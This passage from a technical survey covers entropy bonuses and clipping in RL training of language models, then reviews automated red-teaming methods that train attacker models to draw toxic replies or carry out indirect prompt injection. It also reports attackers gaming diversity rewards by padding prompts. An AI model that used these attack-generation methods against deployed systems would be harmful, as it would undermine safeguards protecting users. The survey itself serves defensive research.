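Unlike in this model, many responses to a real task may be right, which raises the tipping point slightly. With ten acceptable tokens at every position, it rises by about a quarter. A single odd token also rarely ruins a real answer, which lowers the tipping point of a plain bonus. If a random token at some position reduces the chance of success by only six percentage points, the bonus for randomness there outweighs the lost reward once β exceeds 0.06 × 0.084, or about 0.005.

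Training also stops well short of the optimum. The starting model gives most of the vocabulary almost no probability, and the bonus raises the probability of rare tokens only slowly, so a model can work well for some time with a coefficient that would eventually ruin it. On the other hand, GRPO gets no reward signal from a group of outputs that all succeed or all fail, while the bonus still acts on every token. The calculation therefore explains why a threshold exists but can't be used to locate it in a given run.

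### Experiments with a plain bonus

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with two values of the entropy bonus coefficient, β. At β = 0.001 the bonus had little effect, and entropy fell early in training much as it did without one. At β = 0.005 entropy exploded at step 40. When the researchers then gave this model a competition problem, its distribution for the first token was nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary, and its output was largely meaningless. Almost all positions in the output had high entropy, compared with only a small fraction before training.

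They attribute the explosion to the size of the vocabulary and the length of the outputs. A simulated robot such as Hopper controls a few joints for up to about a thousand steps, whereas a language model may choose from more than a hundred thousand tokens at each of several thousand steps. The model can gain the most entropy by spreading probability over useless tokens. They suggest that one odd token then makes the next harder to predict, so uncertainty builds up along the response.

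*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports using a larger coefficient, 0.01, on the same model. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.) Entropy began to rise uncontrollably only after about 400 steps, and responses became much longer at the same time. The two groups used different data and batch sizes, so a coefficient that is safe in one setup may not be safe in another.

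Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tested a plain bonus on this model in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, as did Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*. Each of the four groups also proposed its own method: SIREN (Jiang), OPEFO (Xu), STEER (Hao) and scheduled clipping (Chen). The table gives average accuracy on five or six sets of mathematics problems. The sets differ between studies, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

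| Proposed method | GRPO, no bonus | Plain bonus | Wider upper clipping | Proposed method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 44.2% | 44.5% | Used in all runs | 46.1% |
| OPEFO | 45.5% | 47.8% | 49.8% | 52.4% |
| STEER | 44.2% | 44.5% | 44.7% | 48.6% |
| Scheduled clipping | 51.4% | 50.4% | 53.6% | 56.1% |

The bonus helped in one study, made almost no difference in two and did slight harm in the fourth. A run whose entropy exploded can still score well, because researchers often evaluate the best version of the model saved during training rather than the last. Xu and colleagues chose the version with the highest average on the test problems, so their 47.8% may come from before entropy exploded. Scores also vary widely between laboratories. With the same model and training problems, GRPO without a bonus scored 24.4%, 26.7% and 28.0% on the 2024 AIME in three of the studies.

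Xu and colleagues found that an entropy bonus raised a model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 31.7% but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts from 59.8% to 50.1%. The drop is unexpected, because a bonus should keep a model's answers varied and so raise its chance of solving a problem in many attempts. These figures are noisy. With the bonus, the reported share of problems solved at least once fell from 46.9% for 8 attempts to 43.9% for 16, which cannot happen if the 16 include the same 8.

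Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, explain how entropy can rise without making correct answers more varied. If a model succeeds with probability p, the entropy of its responses is

H = H(success) + p × H(correct responses) + (1 − p) × H(failed responses)

where H(success) is the uncertainty about whether it succeeds. A bonus rewards all three terms alike. There are usually far more ways to fail than to succeed, so the last term has the most room to grow. An attacker could likewise gain entropy by failing in more ways.

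One experiment used 64 puzzles in which the model must find a combination of coins worth a given total. Each puzzle has several right answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the entropy bonus raised the share of correct responses from 6.5% to 9.7%, and the average number of different correct answers in 128 attempts from 1.75 to 1.91. With the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, it reduced the share of correct responses from 98.4% to 0.02%, and the model solved only one of the 64 puzzles. The smaller model had little to gain from more randomness because it already answered almost every puzzle correctly.

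### Limiting the bonus to plausible tokens

Jiang and colleagues designed SIREN, short for selective entropy regularisation, to keep the bonus away from useless tokens. It changes the bonus in three ways:

- At each position, SIREN keeps only the most likely tokens, as many as it takes for their combined probability to reach a set threshold. It rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and computes the entropy of that smaller distribution.
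- Within each response, it counts only the positions with the highest entropy, which tend to be the words that steer the reasoning.
- It replaces the bonus with a penalty, β(H − H₀)², where H is the average entropy at the selected positions and H₀ is its value at the start of training.

A plain bonus pushes entropy up with the same strength whatever its level. SIREN's penalty pushes with strength 2β(H₀ − H), where H is the current entropy and H₀ is its starting value, so the push weakens as entropy approaches H₀ and reverses above it. With β = 0.005, the value at which entropy exploded under the plain bonus, SIREN kept entropy fairly high early in training, and entropy then settled above the level of the other stable runs.

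SIREN's advantage is larger when the model answers each problem several times and is scored on its most common answer. By this measure, SIREN averaged 54.6%, compared with 49.2% for the plain bonus and 49.8% for the best of the other methods. It beat the next-best method by 6.6 points on each of the two AIME tests, but that is a difference of only two problems, since each test has 30.

Removing one component at a time gave the following results:

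| Version | Most common answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full SIREN | 54.6% | 46.1% |
| Entropy over the whole vocabulary | 49.2% | 43.1% |
| All positions counted | 48.9% | 44.0% |
| Ordinary bonus in place of the penalty | 44.3% | 30.6% |
| Penalty only, with no selection | 52.3% | 43.6% |

The thermostat matters most. Without it, entropy rose far too high even at β = 0.0001, although the bonus applied only to plausible tokens at selected positions. The plain bonus over the whole vocabulary had been stable at ten times that coefficient, so a large vocabulary can't fully explain the explosion. One possible reason is that SIREN averages entropy over the selected positions alone, which pushes each of them much harder than averaging over the whole response would. The set of plausible tokens also grows as the distribution flattens, which weakens the limit when it is needed.

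### Explosions without a bonus

Entropy can also explode when nothing in the objective rewards it. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, studied runs in which the reward suddenly collapsed. They trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on mathematics and on questions that require searching Wikipedia. They deliberately chose clipping limits that made training unstable. A token's probability could rise tenfold before the upper limit took effect, whereas the usual limit is a rise of 20% or 28%. In all four combinations of model and data, entropy rose sharply as the reward collapsed.

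To find the updates responsible, they estimated how much each one changes entropy. If the model samples token s with advantage A, the update raises the score of s and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. Combining this with the derivative of entropy gives

ΔH ≈ −ηρA [p(s)(log p(s) + H) − Σ p(j)²(log p(j) + H)]

where η is the learning rate and ρ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. The sum is over all tokens j. For a model choosing among three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, with ρ = 1, the changes in units of η are:

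| Probability of the sampled token | Advantage of +1 | Advantage of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| 0.09 | +0.37 | −0.37 |
| 0.01 | +0.23 | −0.23 |

The signs match the covariance formula, but each update on the common token has a much weaker effect than one on a rare token.

The formula ignores that all tokens share the same network, but its accumulated estimates track measured entropy fairly well in real training, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.95 up to the point of collapse. Hao and colleagues tested a similar estimate against the true change at individual positions and found rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72. The covariance that Cui and colleagues used reached at most 0.08 on the same test.

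YSS and colleagues then used the estimate to decide which updates to skip. When they skipped updates predicted to raise entropy by more than 0.1 or 0.2, training stayed stable in all four combinations. When they also skipped updates predicted to lower entropy by more than 0.1, the reward collapsed sooner than when they skipped no updates. For example, the reward for Gemma3-4B on mathematics collapsed after about 250 steps when they skipped both kinds of update and after about 500 when they skipped none, but it did not collapse when they skipped only the entropy-raising updates.

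The two-sided filter skips more updates than the one-sided filter, yet it made training less stable, so smaller changes to the model cannot explain why skipping updates stabilises training. Stricter filtering also kept training stable for longer. With Qwen3-4B on the search questions, training collapsed at about step 160 with no filter and step 700 with a threshold of 0.2, and remained stable with a threshold of 0.1. The effect was in the same direction in two repeats with different random seeds.

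However, the experiment does not fully separate the effects of entropy from those of learning. In the three-token example, the two-sided filter would skip every update on the two rarer tokens, including the penalties that teach the model to stop using bad ones. Removing those penalties could lower the reward directly, with the rise in entropy as a side effect. Consistent with this explanation, entropy rose and the reward collapsed when the researchers trained another model only on tokens that were likely in their context, but the model remained stable when they trained it only on the less likely tokens.

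These findings come from runs that the researchers set up to fail. With ordinary clipping limits, entropy in language models usually falls during training, so a filter that removes entropy-raising updates would make it fall faster.

### Clipping limits as a control on entropy

Xu and colleagues checked token by token why widening the upper clipping limit raises entropy. They found that most updates blocked by the upper limit would have raised entropy, while most blocked by the lower limit would have lowered it. A wider upper limit can raise a token's probability only if that token appeared in a successful output, so unlike an entropy bonus, it does not reward randomness itself.

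Even so, the clipping limit has to be chosen as carefully as a bonus coefficient. In the four-study table above, wider clipping beat the plain bonus in all three studies that compared them, but by only 0.2 points in one. Xu and colleagues also saw entropy oscillate noticeably. In the runs by YSS and colleagues, the tenfold limit was wide enough for training to break down.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters at Nvidia and got their best results with an upper limit of 40%. Narrowing the lower limit from 20% to 10% raised entropy but gave worse results.

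Chen and colleagues change the limits during training. In their most successful schedule, the upper limit starts wide for rare tokens and narrow for common ones, which raises entropy, and gradually returns to 20% by the midpoint. In the second half, the lower limit gradually widens for rare tokens, so penalties can lower their probability further and entropy falls. This schedule, which resembles the decaying bonus in the gridworld, reached 33.1% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, compared with 24.4% for GRPO and 30.5% for a fixed wider limit. Switching halfway through training gave better validation accuracy than switching after 30%, 40% or 60%.

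### A small KL penalty

A KL penalty avoids the tipping point because it pulls the model towards its original behaviour instead of towards uniform randomness. Suppose the original model answers a problem correctly 10% of the time. With a penalty on the whole response, the optimal policy is right with probability

0.1 exp(1/β) / (0.1 exp(1/β) + 0.9)

This is 99.96% at β = 0.1 and 23% at β = 1, and it never falls below 10%, regardless of vocabulary size or response length. A KL coefficient that is far too large therefore leaves the model unchanged, rather than making its output random as an oversized entropy coefficient does.

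Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with no KL penalty against three remedies for entropy collapse: a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001, wider upper clipping, and an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below a target. All three reduced the collapse. They judged the adaptive bonus the most flexible but the most sensitive, because its target needs careful tuning. Their final method combined the KL penalty with wider clipping.

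Jiang's group and Hao's group left out the KL penalty, and Hao's group cites earlier work in which removing it improved performance and exploration. Liu and colleagues suggest that the right choice depends on the starting model. A base model that has not yet learned to write out its reasoning has to change a great deal, and the penalty limits that change. Their own model could already reason coherently, so it was useful to keep it close to its starting point during training.

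Even then, in long runs the penalty grew as the model moved away from the original, until it dominated the loss and progress slowed. The researchers therefore replaced the reference policy from time to time with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimiser. In one case this restored performance on programming problems after a sharp drop. Their comparison of remedies tracked entropy, which does not necessarily reflect how varied the model's answers are.

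### Balancing gains and losses of entropy

Clipping can't control entropy when the model is updated only once per batch. The policy being updated is still the one that generated the samples, so every probability ratio is 1 and the clipping limits never take effect. Xu and colleagues designed on-policy entropy flow optimisation (OPEFO) for this case.

OPEFO estimates how much each sampled token's update will change entropy, and divides the updates into those that raise it and those that lower it. Let U be the total predicted rise and D the total predicted fall. OPEFO multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, with

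λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

If D = 3 and U = 1, then λ = 0.5. The total rise becomes 1.5 × 1 and the total fall 0.5 × 3, so they cancel. The method recalculates λ for every batch and has no coefficient to tune. Every update still comes from the advantages, with only its weight changed, so the method adds no separate reward for randomness.

In the experiments, entropy stayed stable under OPEFO, but it collapsed under GRPO and exploded with the plain bonus. OPEFO averaged 52.4% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 51.9% on Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 45.5% and 44.8% for GRPO. Much of this gain came from making a single update per batch, with a higher learning rate to match. GRPO with these changes scored 50.1% on both models, and OPEFO added about two points. This version of GRPO outperformed the plain bonus and wider clipping even though its entropy collapsed, which is further evidence that low entropy does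 not necessarily mean low accuracy.

The evidence for the balancing step itself is weaker than Xu and colleagues suggest. To test it, they fixed λ at 0.001, its average during training, and reported an improvement from 45.5% to 49.8%. The 45.5% baseline is labelled as the version with one update per batch, but its scores match those of ordinary GRPO on every test. The version with one update per batch scored 50.1%. Fixing λ gave no improvement over that, and applying λ to only one group of updates gained at most 0.7 points.

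An average λ of 0.001 also means that the predicted falls in entropy exceeded the predicted rises by only about 0.2%. An imbalance this small might still drain entropy over many updates, but it doesn't fit well with the paper's description of it as severe.

### Opposite corrections that both seem to work

The studies differ in which updates they suppress. YSS and colleagues stabilised training by skipping updates that raise entropy, while OPEFO strengthens those updates whenever entropy would otherwise fall. The two approaches suit opposite problems, since entropy was rising out of control in the runs of YSS and colleagues and vanishing in those of Xu and colleagues. OPEFO's λ would turn negative if rises in entropy outweighed falls, so OPEFO could in principle correct either problem, but Xu and colleagues tested it only where entropy tended to fall. SIREN's penalty and Nvidia's adaptive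 bonus also respond to the current level of entropy, unlike a bonus with a fixed coefficient.

STEER is harder to reconcile with the filtering experiments. It reduces the weight of any update with a large predicted effect on entropy, whether up or down, and Hao and colleagues found that this stabilised training. The two-sided filter of YSS and colleagues also acted in both directions, but it hastened collapse. The strength of the intervention may explain the difference. STEER never reduced an update's weight below 70% in the main experiments, so the model still learned from every token, while the filter discarded updates.

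Hao and colleagues also trained with almost no clipping, much as YSS and colleagues did, but GRPO's entropy fell instead of exploding. Adding a plain bonus made entropy rise rapidly, yet average accuracy was 46.0%, slightly higher than the 44.9% without it. The two groups used different models and training methods, and neither tested why their results differed. A rapid rise in entropy is therefore a warning sign, but performance does not always collapse when it happens.

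## Rewarding attack generators for randomness and novelty

Researchers ran into mode collapse as soon as they used reinforcement learning to train one language model to find failures in another. They first tried to prevent it with a KL penalty, and later with an entropy bonus combined with rewards for novelty.

### More success, less variety

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher to write questions for a chatbot based on the same model. A smaller classifier judged whether each reply was offensive. Before any further training, Gopher wrote half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. The researchers fine-tuned Gopher on these successful questions, then trained it with an actor-critic algorithm. The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's estimated probability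 that the reply is offensive.

The training loss included a KL penalty, with the fine-tuned model as the reference, to keep the attacker from repeating a single successful question. The penalty had weight w, and the reinforcement-learning term had weight 1 − w. Self-BLEU measured variety by comparing the word sequences in each question with those in the attacker's other questions. A higher score means more overlap.

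| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher before training | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuned on successful questions | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, w = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, w = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, w = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human testers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

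Lowering w from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the success rate. But 78% of the resulting questions contained the same word, because the attack generator had converged on questions about one imaginary situation.

The form of the reward magnifies the effect of lowering w from 0.4 to 0.3. Dividing the loss by 1 − w gives a KL coefficient of w/(1 − w), which falls from 0.67 to 0.43. The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each question's original probability by exp(reward/coefficient). If the fine-tuned model finds two questions equally likely, one with r = 0.9 and the other with r = 0.99, the second becomes 32 times as likely as the first at w = 0.4 and about 215 times as likely at w = 0.3. Because of the logarithm, raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much reward as raising it from 0 to 0.9, so the attacker gains a lot by perfecting a question that already works.

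No method was best at both success and variety. Perez and colleagues thought the varied attackers were useful for coverage and the successful ones for imitating determined adversaries. *No Offense Taken* (2023), a small replication with GPT-2 models, reports a similar trade-off. Its most successful attacker drew offensive replies 69% of the time and had a Self-BLEU of 59. An attacker that relied on prompting alone drew them 2% of the time and had a Self-BLEU of 37.

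### A reward for prompts unlike earlier ones

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, kept the KL penalty and added both an entropy bonus and rewards for novelty. If x is the attacker's prompt, y the target's reply and κ the KL coefficient, their attacker maximises the average of

R(y) − κ log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) − β log π(x) + N_words(x) + N_meaning(x)

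The terms are as follows:

- R(y) is the attack reward, a classifier's estimate between 0 and 1 that the reply is toxic.
- The second term is the KL penalty, which keeps prompts close to natural language. The researchers set κ to 0.001.
- The third term is the entropy bonus, with β set to 0.01.
- N_words is the negative of Self-BLEU, with every prompt from earlier in the training run as the comparison set.
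- N_meaning uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It is the negative of the cosine similarity between the new prompt's embedding and those of earlier prompts. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.

Both novelty rewards had a weight of 1.

The entropy bonus and the novelty rewards were meant to solve separate problems. The bonus was there to keep the attacker varied without a stronger KL penalty, which would tie it to a reference model that may be bad at finding attacks. Leaving out the novelty rewards, the ideal policy is proportional to

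π_ref(x)^(κ/(κ+β)) × exp(R/(κ+β))

where R is now the average attack reward for prompt x. With Hong and colleagues' coefficients, the exponent on π_ref is 1/11. Suppose two prompts earn the same reward, but the reference model finds one a million times less likely than the other. Under a KL penalty alone, the attacker would keep that ratio of a million. With the bonus, the ratio shrinks to about 3.5.

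The novelty rewards were included because an entropy bonus doesn't depend on which prompts the attacker has already tried. An attacker that picks one of three successful prompts at random earns the same bonus after a thousand repetitions as at the start. A novelty reward falls as the same prompts accumulate in the history, so the attacker has an incentive to try different ones. This makes it a form of directed exploration, like the methods that solved DeepSea.

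### How much the entropy bonus contributed

The attacker was a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters, trained with PPO. In the first task, it added words to the opening of a film review so that another GPT-2 model would continue the text with something toxic. In the second, it wrote prompts for two models trained to follow instructions, one based on GPT-2 and the other Dolly, which has 7 billion parameters. The researchers also penalised gibberish in the second task. They measured the diversity of successful prompts by word overlap and by distance between embeddings.

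On film reviews, the curiosity-driven attacker succeeded about as often as one trained with only the attack reward and the KL penalty, but its successful prompts were much more diverse. On instructions, its prompts were more diverse and it succeeded more often. A rival method rewarded variety in the target's replies instead of in the prompts, and it produced less diverse attacks. In the examples given for Dolly, that attacker repeats one prompt almost word for word and gets a different reply each time.

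Hong and colleagues then tested the terms separately on film reviews. The entropy bonus alone slightly raised the success rate and the diversity of embeddings, but did not change the diversity of wording. Each novelty reward increased diversity, and the one based on word overlap improved both measures of diversity. Adding the bonus to both novelty rewards gave the most diverse attacks, at a similar success rate. Trying other KL coefficients or a higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, did not match the full method.

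This is fairly good evidence that novelty rewards do more than a small entropy bonus, but the comparison favours novelty rewards because they reward almost the same quantities that the diversity measures record. The comparison also included the bonus alone at only one strength. With the novelty rewards in place, results changed little for bonus coefficients below 1, and the success rate dropped considerably at 1.

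The paper's best-known result concerns Llama 2, a chat model that Meta had trained with human feedback to avoid toxic replies. In Meta's tests with a curated set of prompts, it gave no toxic replies. The curiosity-driven attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier labelled toxic. However, the four examples in the paper's main text are harmless questions about subjects such as careers and college football. The replies are polite but confused, and sometimes dismissive, yet the classifier gave them a toxicity probability of 51% to 94%. At least some of the 196 therefore look like classifier errors rather than failures of Llama 2.

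Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to attack the same model, and none of their 100 attempts succeeded. That is too few attempts to show much about how people compare with the automated attacker. The attackers in the other instruction-following experiments generated about 40,000 prompts each. If the attacker generated as many against Llama 2, about 0.5% of them succeeded, and at that rate 100 attempts would all fail about 60% of the time.

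### Why novelty wears off

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a flaw in the semantic novelty reward. The reward compares each new prompt with the average of all previous prompts, and as their number grows, adding one more hardly changes the average.

Suppose the history holds t prompts and a new prompt has an average similarity of s to them, so its novelty reward is −s. If the attacker repeats the prompt exactly, the history now includes one identical copy, and the average similarity becomes (ts + 1)/(t + 1). The reward has fallen by

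(1 − s)/(t + 1)

With s = 0.2, that is 0.0008 after 1,000 prompts and 0.0000016 after 500,000, which is roughly the number of prompts in one of Zhao and colleagues' training runs. Once the attacker finds a prompt unlike most of its history, it can keep repeating it with almost no loss of reward. The word-overlap reward has less of this problem because it compares each prompt with the closest matches in the history instead of averaging over all of it.

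DiveR-CT compares each prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. Once the history contains 16 copies of a prompt, all the neighbours are identical to it and the reward is at its minimum, however long the history is.

DiveR-CT's second change is to the attack reward. Hong and colleagues' attacker earns more for a reply with a toxicity score of 0.96 than for one with 0.83, although a developer would want to fix both. DiveR-CT only requires the average score to reach a chosen threshold, such as 0.7. A multiplier on the attack score rises while the average is below the threshold and falls once the average is above it, so the attacker can improve novelty instead of pushing the score higher. DiveR-CT treats gibberish in the same way and keeps the KL penalty and the entropy bonus.

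They tested the method with small GPT-2 models as both attacker and target. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the weight of the attack reward in Hong and colleagues' method so that success rates roughly matched. In this table, higher numbers mean more diversity, and the Vendi score reflects the effective number of distinct prompts in a sample:

| Method | Success rate | Diversity of wording | Average distance in meaning | Vendi score for meaning |
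|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack reward and KL penalty only | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity-driven | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity-driven | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

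The curiosity-driven method already did far better than plain reinforcement learning. Compared with the curiosity-driven method, DiveR-CT increased the average distance in meaning between prompts by only 5% to 13%, but it raised the Vendi score by about 50%. The Vendi score is the better test of whether the attacker stopped repeating itself, because a few unusual prompts, repeated often, can produce a large average distance.

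The thresholds seem to have mattered more than comparing only with nearest neighbours. When Zhao and colleagues kept the thresholds but compared prompts with the whole history, the Vendi score was 0.117 at a success rate of 69%, close to the full method's 0.123 and well above the curiosity-driven method's 0.084. Adding nearest neighbours to the curiosity-driven method, without thresholds, raised its score from 0.083 to 0.102. The stagnation they derived is real, but removing it accounts for less of the improvement than the thresholds do.

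A threshold also adapts to the difficulty of the target. With fixed weights, an attacker facing a well-defended model can get more reward from novelty than from its rare successes. Against chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, the curiosity-driven attacker's success rate dropped sharply at its default weights, while DiveR-CT kept its success rate and produced more diverse prompts. These results again depend on an unreliable classifier, since some of the printed replies it labelled toxic are plain refusals.

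Zhao and colleagues checked for this kind of error by rescoring the attacks on the GPT-2 target with a second classifier not used in training. The success rate of the attacker trained only for reward fell steeply. At every level of success, the rate fell less for DiveR-CT's attacks than for the curiosity-driven ones, perhaps because DiveR-CT's training put less pressure on the attacker to maximise the first classifier's scores.

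The DiveR-CT paper also tested whether diverse attacks are more useful for defence, a test that does not depend on any measure of diversity. For each attack method, the GPT-2 target was fine-tuned on successful attacks paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary instructions, and then tested against three outside collections of attacks. The model trained on DiveR-CT's attacks resisted best, followed by those trained on attacks from curiosity-driven and then plain reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning did not reduce general ability. The result supports the case for diversity, but only for one small target that had weak defences to begin with.

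### Diversity from padding

The novelty rewards count a prompt that looks different as a different attack. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker can easily raise its measured diversity by adding arbitrary text to its attacks.

Word overlap can be measured as the share of a prompt's neighbouring word pairs that also appear in an earlier prompt, so an attacker can lower it by adding new words to an old attack. A ten-word attack has nine such pairs, and all nine match if the attacker repeats it exactly. If the attacker adds ten new words at the end, the prompt has 19 pairs and only nine match, so the overlap falls from 100% to 47% although the attack is the same.

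An entropy bonus also encourages the generator to pad its prompts. Ten tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 add 108 nats to the entropy of a prompt. With Hong and colleagues' β of 0.01, those tokens add 1.08 to the reward, more than the most toxic reply can add. A gibberish penalty discourages padding with random tokens, but it doesn't discourage padding with fluent text.

Beutel and colleagues therefore added a length penalty that removes up to half of the reward for a long attack. They also considered short attacks more valuable to find, because ordinary users are more likely to discover them by accident.

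### Separate goals, and a measure of style

The length penalty was one part of a larger redesign. Beutel and colleagues first had a language model write many goals, each describing something the target should not do, rather than relying on the attacker to produce variety by itself. They also converted existing human attacks into goals. Each goal came with its own yes-or-no question about the target's reply, which a judge model could answer to determine whether an attack had succeeded. An additional reward for staying close to an example attack for the goal helped keep attacks for different goals distinct.

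Attacks on different goals can follow the same pattern, such as one fictional framing with a new subject. To discourage this, the researchers had the attacker write five attacks in a row for each goal and rewarded each one for differing from the most similar earlier attack. This reward avoids the stagnation that Zhao and colleagues described because it uses the closest match in a short history.

They then tried to measure differences in style alone by removing the part of each embedding that reflects the goal. Suppose embeddings have three dimensions, where the first two represent two different goals and the third represents style. Two attacks at (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.36, so they look quite different. Without the first two dimensions, each has only the 0.6 left and their similarity is 1, because the attacks differ only in their goals. In real embeddings,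 the researchers found the goal dimensions from the example attacks in each training batch.

The attacker was about the size of GPT-3.5 and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. In the first test, the attacker had to make the target produce unsafe text. The averages, with standard deviations where the paper gives them, come from ten attacks in a row for each goal:

| Method | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
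|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Attack reward only | 96% ± 5 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69% ± 42 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals and example attacks | 89% ± 5 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, with several attacks in a row | 86% ± 9 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, rewarded for style differences | 79% ± 13 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

All the trained attackers had the length penalty. The full method had more than twice the style diversity of the curiosity-driven method and a higher average success rate, but the curiosity-driven method's success rate varied so much between its three runs that the difference in success means little. The researchers also compared the curiosity-driven method's prompts only with the last ten batches, whereas Hong and colleagues had used the whole history. The researchers noted that this method's attacks scored fairly well on diversity but looked very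 similar to a human reader.

The assigned goals contributed less than the design suggests. Measured by the yes-or-no questions, the attackers trained on several attacks in a row achieved their goals only 3% of the time, and the single-attack version did so 15% of the time. They usually produced other unsafe text instead. The success reward averaged the goal score and a general moderation score, so an attacker could earn half of it while ignoring the goal. In a separate test with one run per version, the reward for staying close to the example attack increased diversity, but the goal question alone did not.

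The second test used indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction in material the target reads, such as a web page, to make it do something the user did not ask for. The goals were harmless, such as adding a link or a phrase. The goal question was the only measure of success, so the attacker had to pursue the goal it was given. Prompting had a success rate of 2% and a style diversity of 0.78. The figures were 32% and 0.56 with single attacks, 42% and 0.50 with several in a row, and 35% and 0.62 with the style reward. Compared with single attacks, asking for several different attacks raised success but not style diversity, which rose only when the reward measured style directly.

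The printed examples suggest that even this measure captures tone more than strategy. The attacker trained with the style reward changes its phrasing and often adds slang at the end, but it usually makes the same plain request for extra content at the start of the answer. A developer who blocked that request would probably stop most variants. Beutel and colleagues acknowledged that the field lacked a good measure of diversity. They also reported that results varied a lot between runs and depended on small choices in the reward.

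### Diversity rewards in 2026

The target models in these experiments are now several generations old, but the difficulties found in them remain. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes attackers trained from Qwen3-8B. Adding a diversity reward sometimes made attacks both more varied and more successful on unfamiliar tasks, but it made training less stable, and some runs collapsed. The more successful trained attackers also tended to produce more varied attacks, so the trade-off that Perez and colleagues found does not hold in every setup.

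Changing the target during training may only delay the attacker's loss of diversity. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), updating the defender delayed this loss, but the difference had disappeared by iteration 24. *GPT-Red* (2026), however, reports strong diversity in an attacker trained by self-play, even between attempts at the same task. This assessment is based on reading the attacks, which avoids the padding problem but makes attackers hard to compare. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that the attackers it studied could satisfy diversity regularisers by rewording a few strategies, while their coverage of unseen attacks stopped improving.

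## Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

Curiosity-driven attackers maximise a score that includes terms for variety. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is instead trained to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. On the three levers with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, it would pull A 53% of the time, B 47% and C never. An attacker trained this way should keep using every attack that works, and it needs no measure of how much two attacks differ. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained such an attacker in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* and compared it with several others, including a curiosity-driven one.

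### The training condition

Their reward for a prompt x is

R(x) = exp(L(x)/β) × π_ref(x)

A classifier gives each of five replies from the target a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and L(x) is the average logarithm of those scores. π_ref(x) is the probability that the attacker gave the prompt before this training, so it is higher for natural language. With β = 0.1, the value they used, the first factor is the geometric mean of the toxicity scores raised to the tenth power. It is 0.90 for a prompt whose replies all score 0.99, 0.35 if they all score 0.9 and 0.001 if they all score 0.5.

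Sampling in proportion to reward means that π(x) = R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. There are far too many prompts to add up, so the method treats Z as one more number to learn. It minimises the trajectory balance loss,

(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

which is zero for every prompt only if π(x) = R(x)/Z. Suppose there are two prompts with rewards of 3 and 1, so that Z = 4 and the right probabilities are 75% and 25%. If the attacker writes the first prompt 90% of the time, the bracket is log(4 × 0.9/3), or +0.18, and training lowers that prompt's probability although it is the better attack. For the second prompt the bracket is log(4 × 0.1/1), or −0.92, and training raises its probability. A method that maximises reward would keep moving towards the first prompt.

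The condition applies to every prompt, whatever its source, so the attacker can learn from old prompts as well as new ones. Lee and colleagues drew about half of the training prompts from a replay buffer. The current attacker generated the rest, sometimes with the randomness of its sampling raised or lowered.

### A second stage of supervised training

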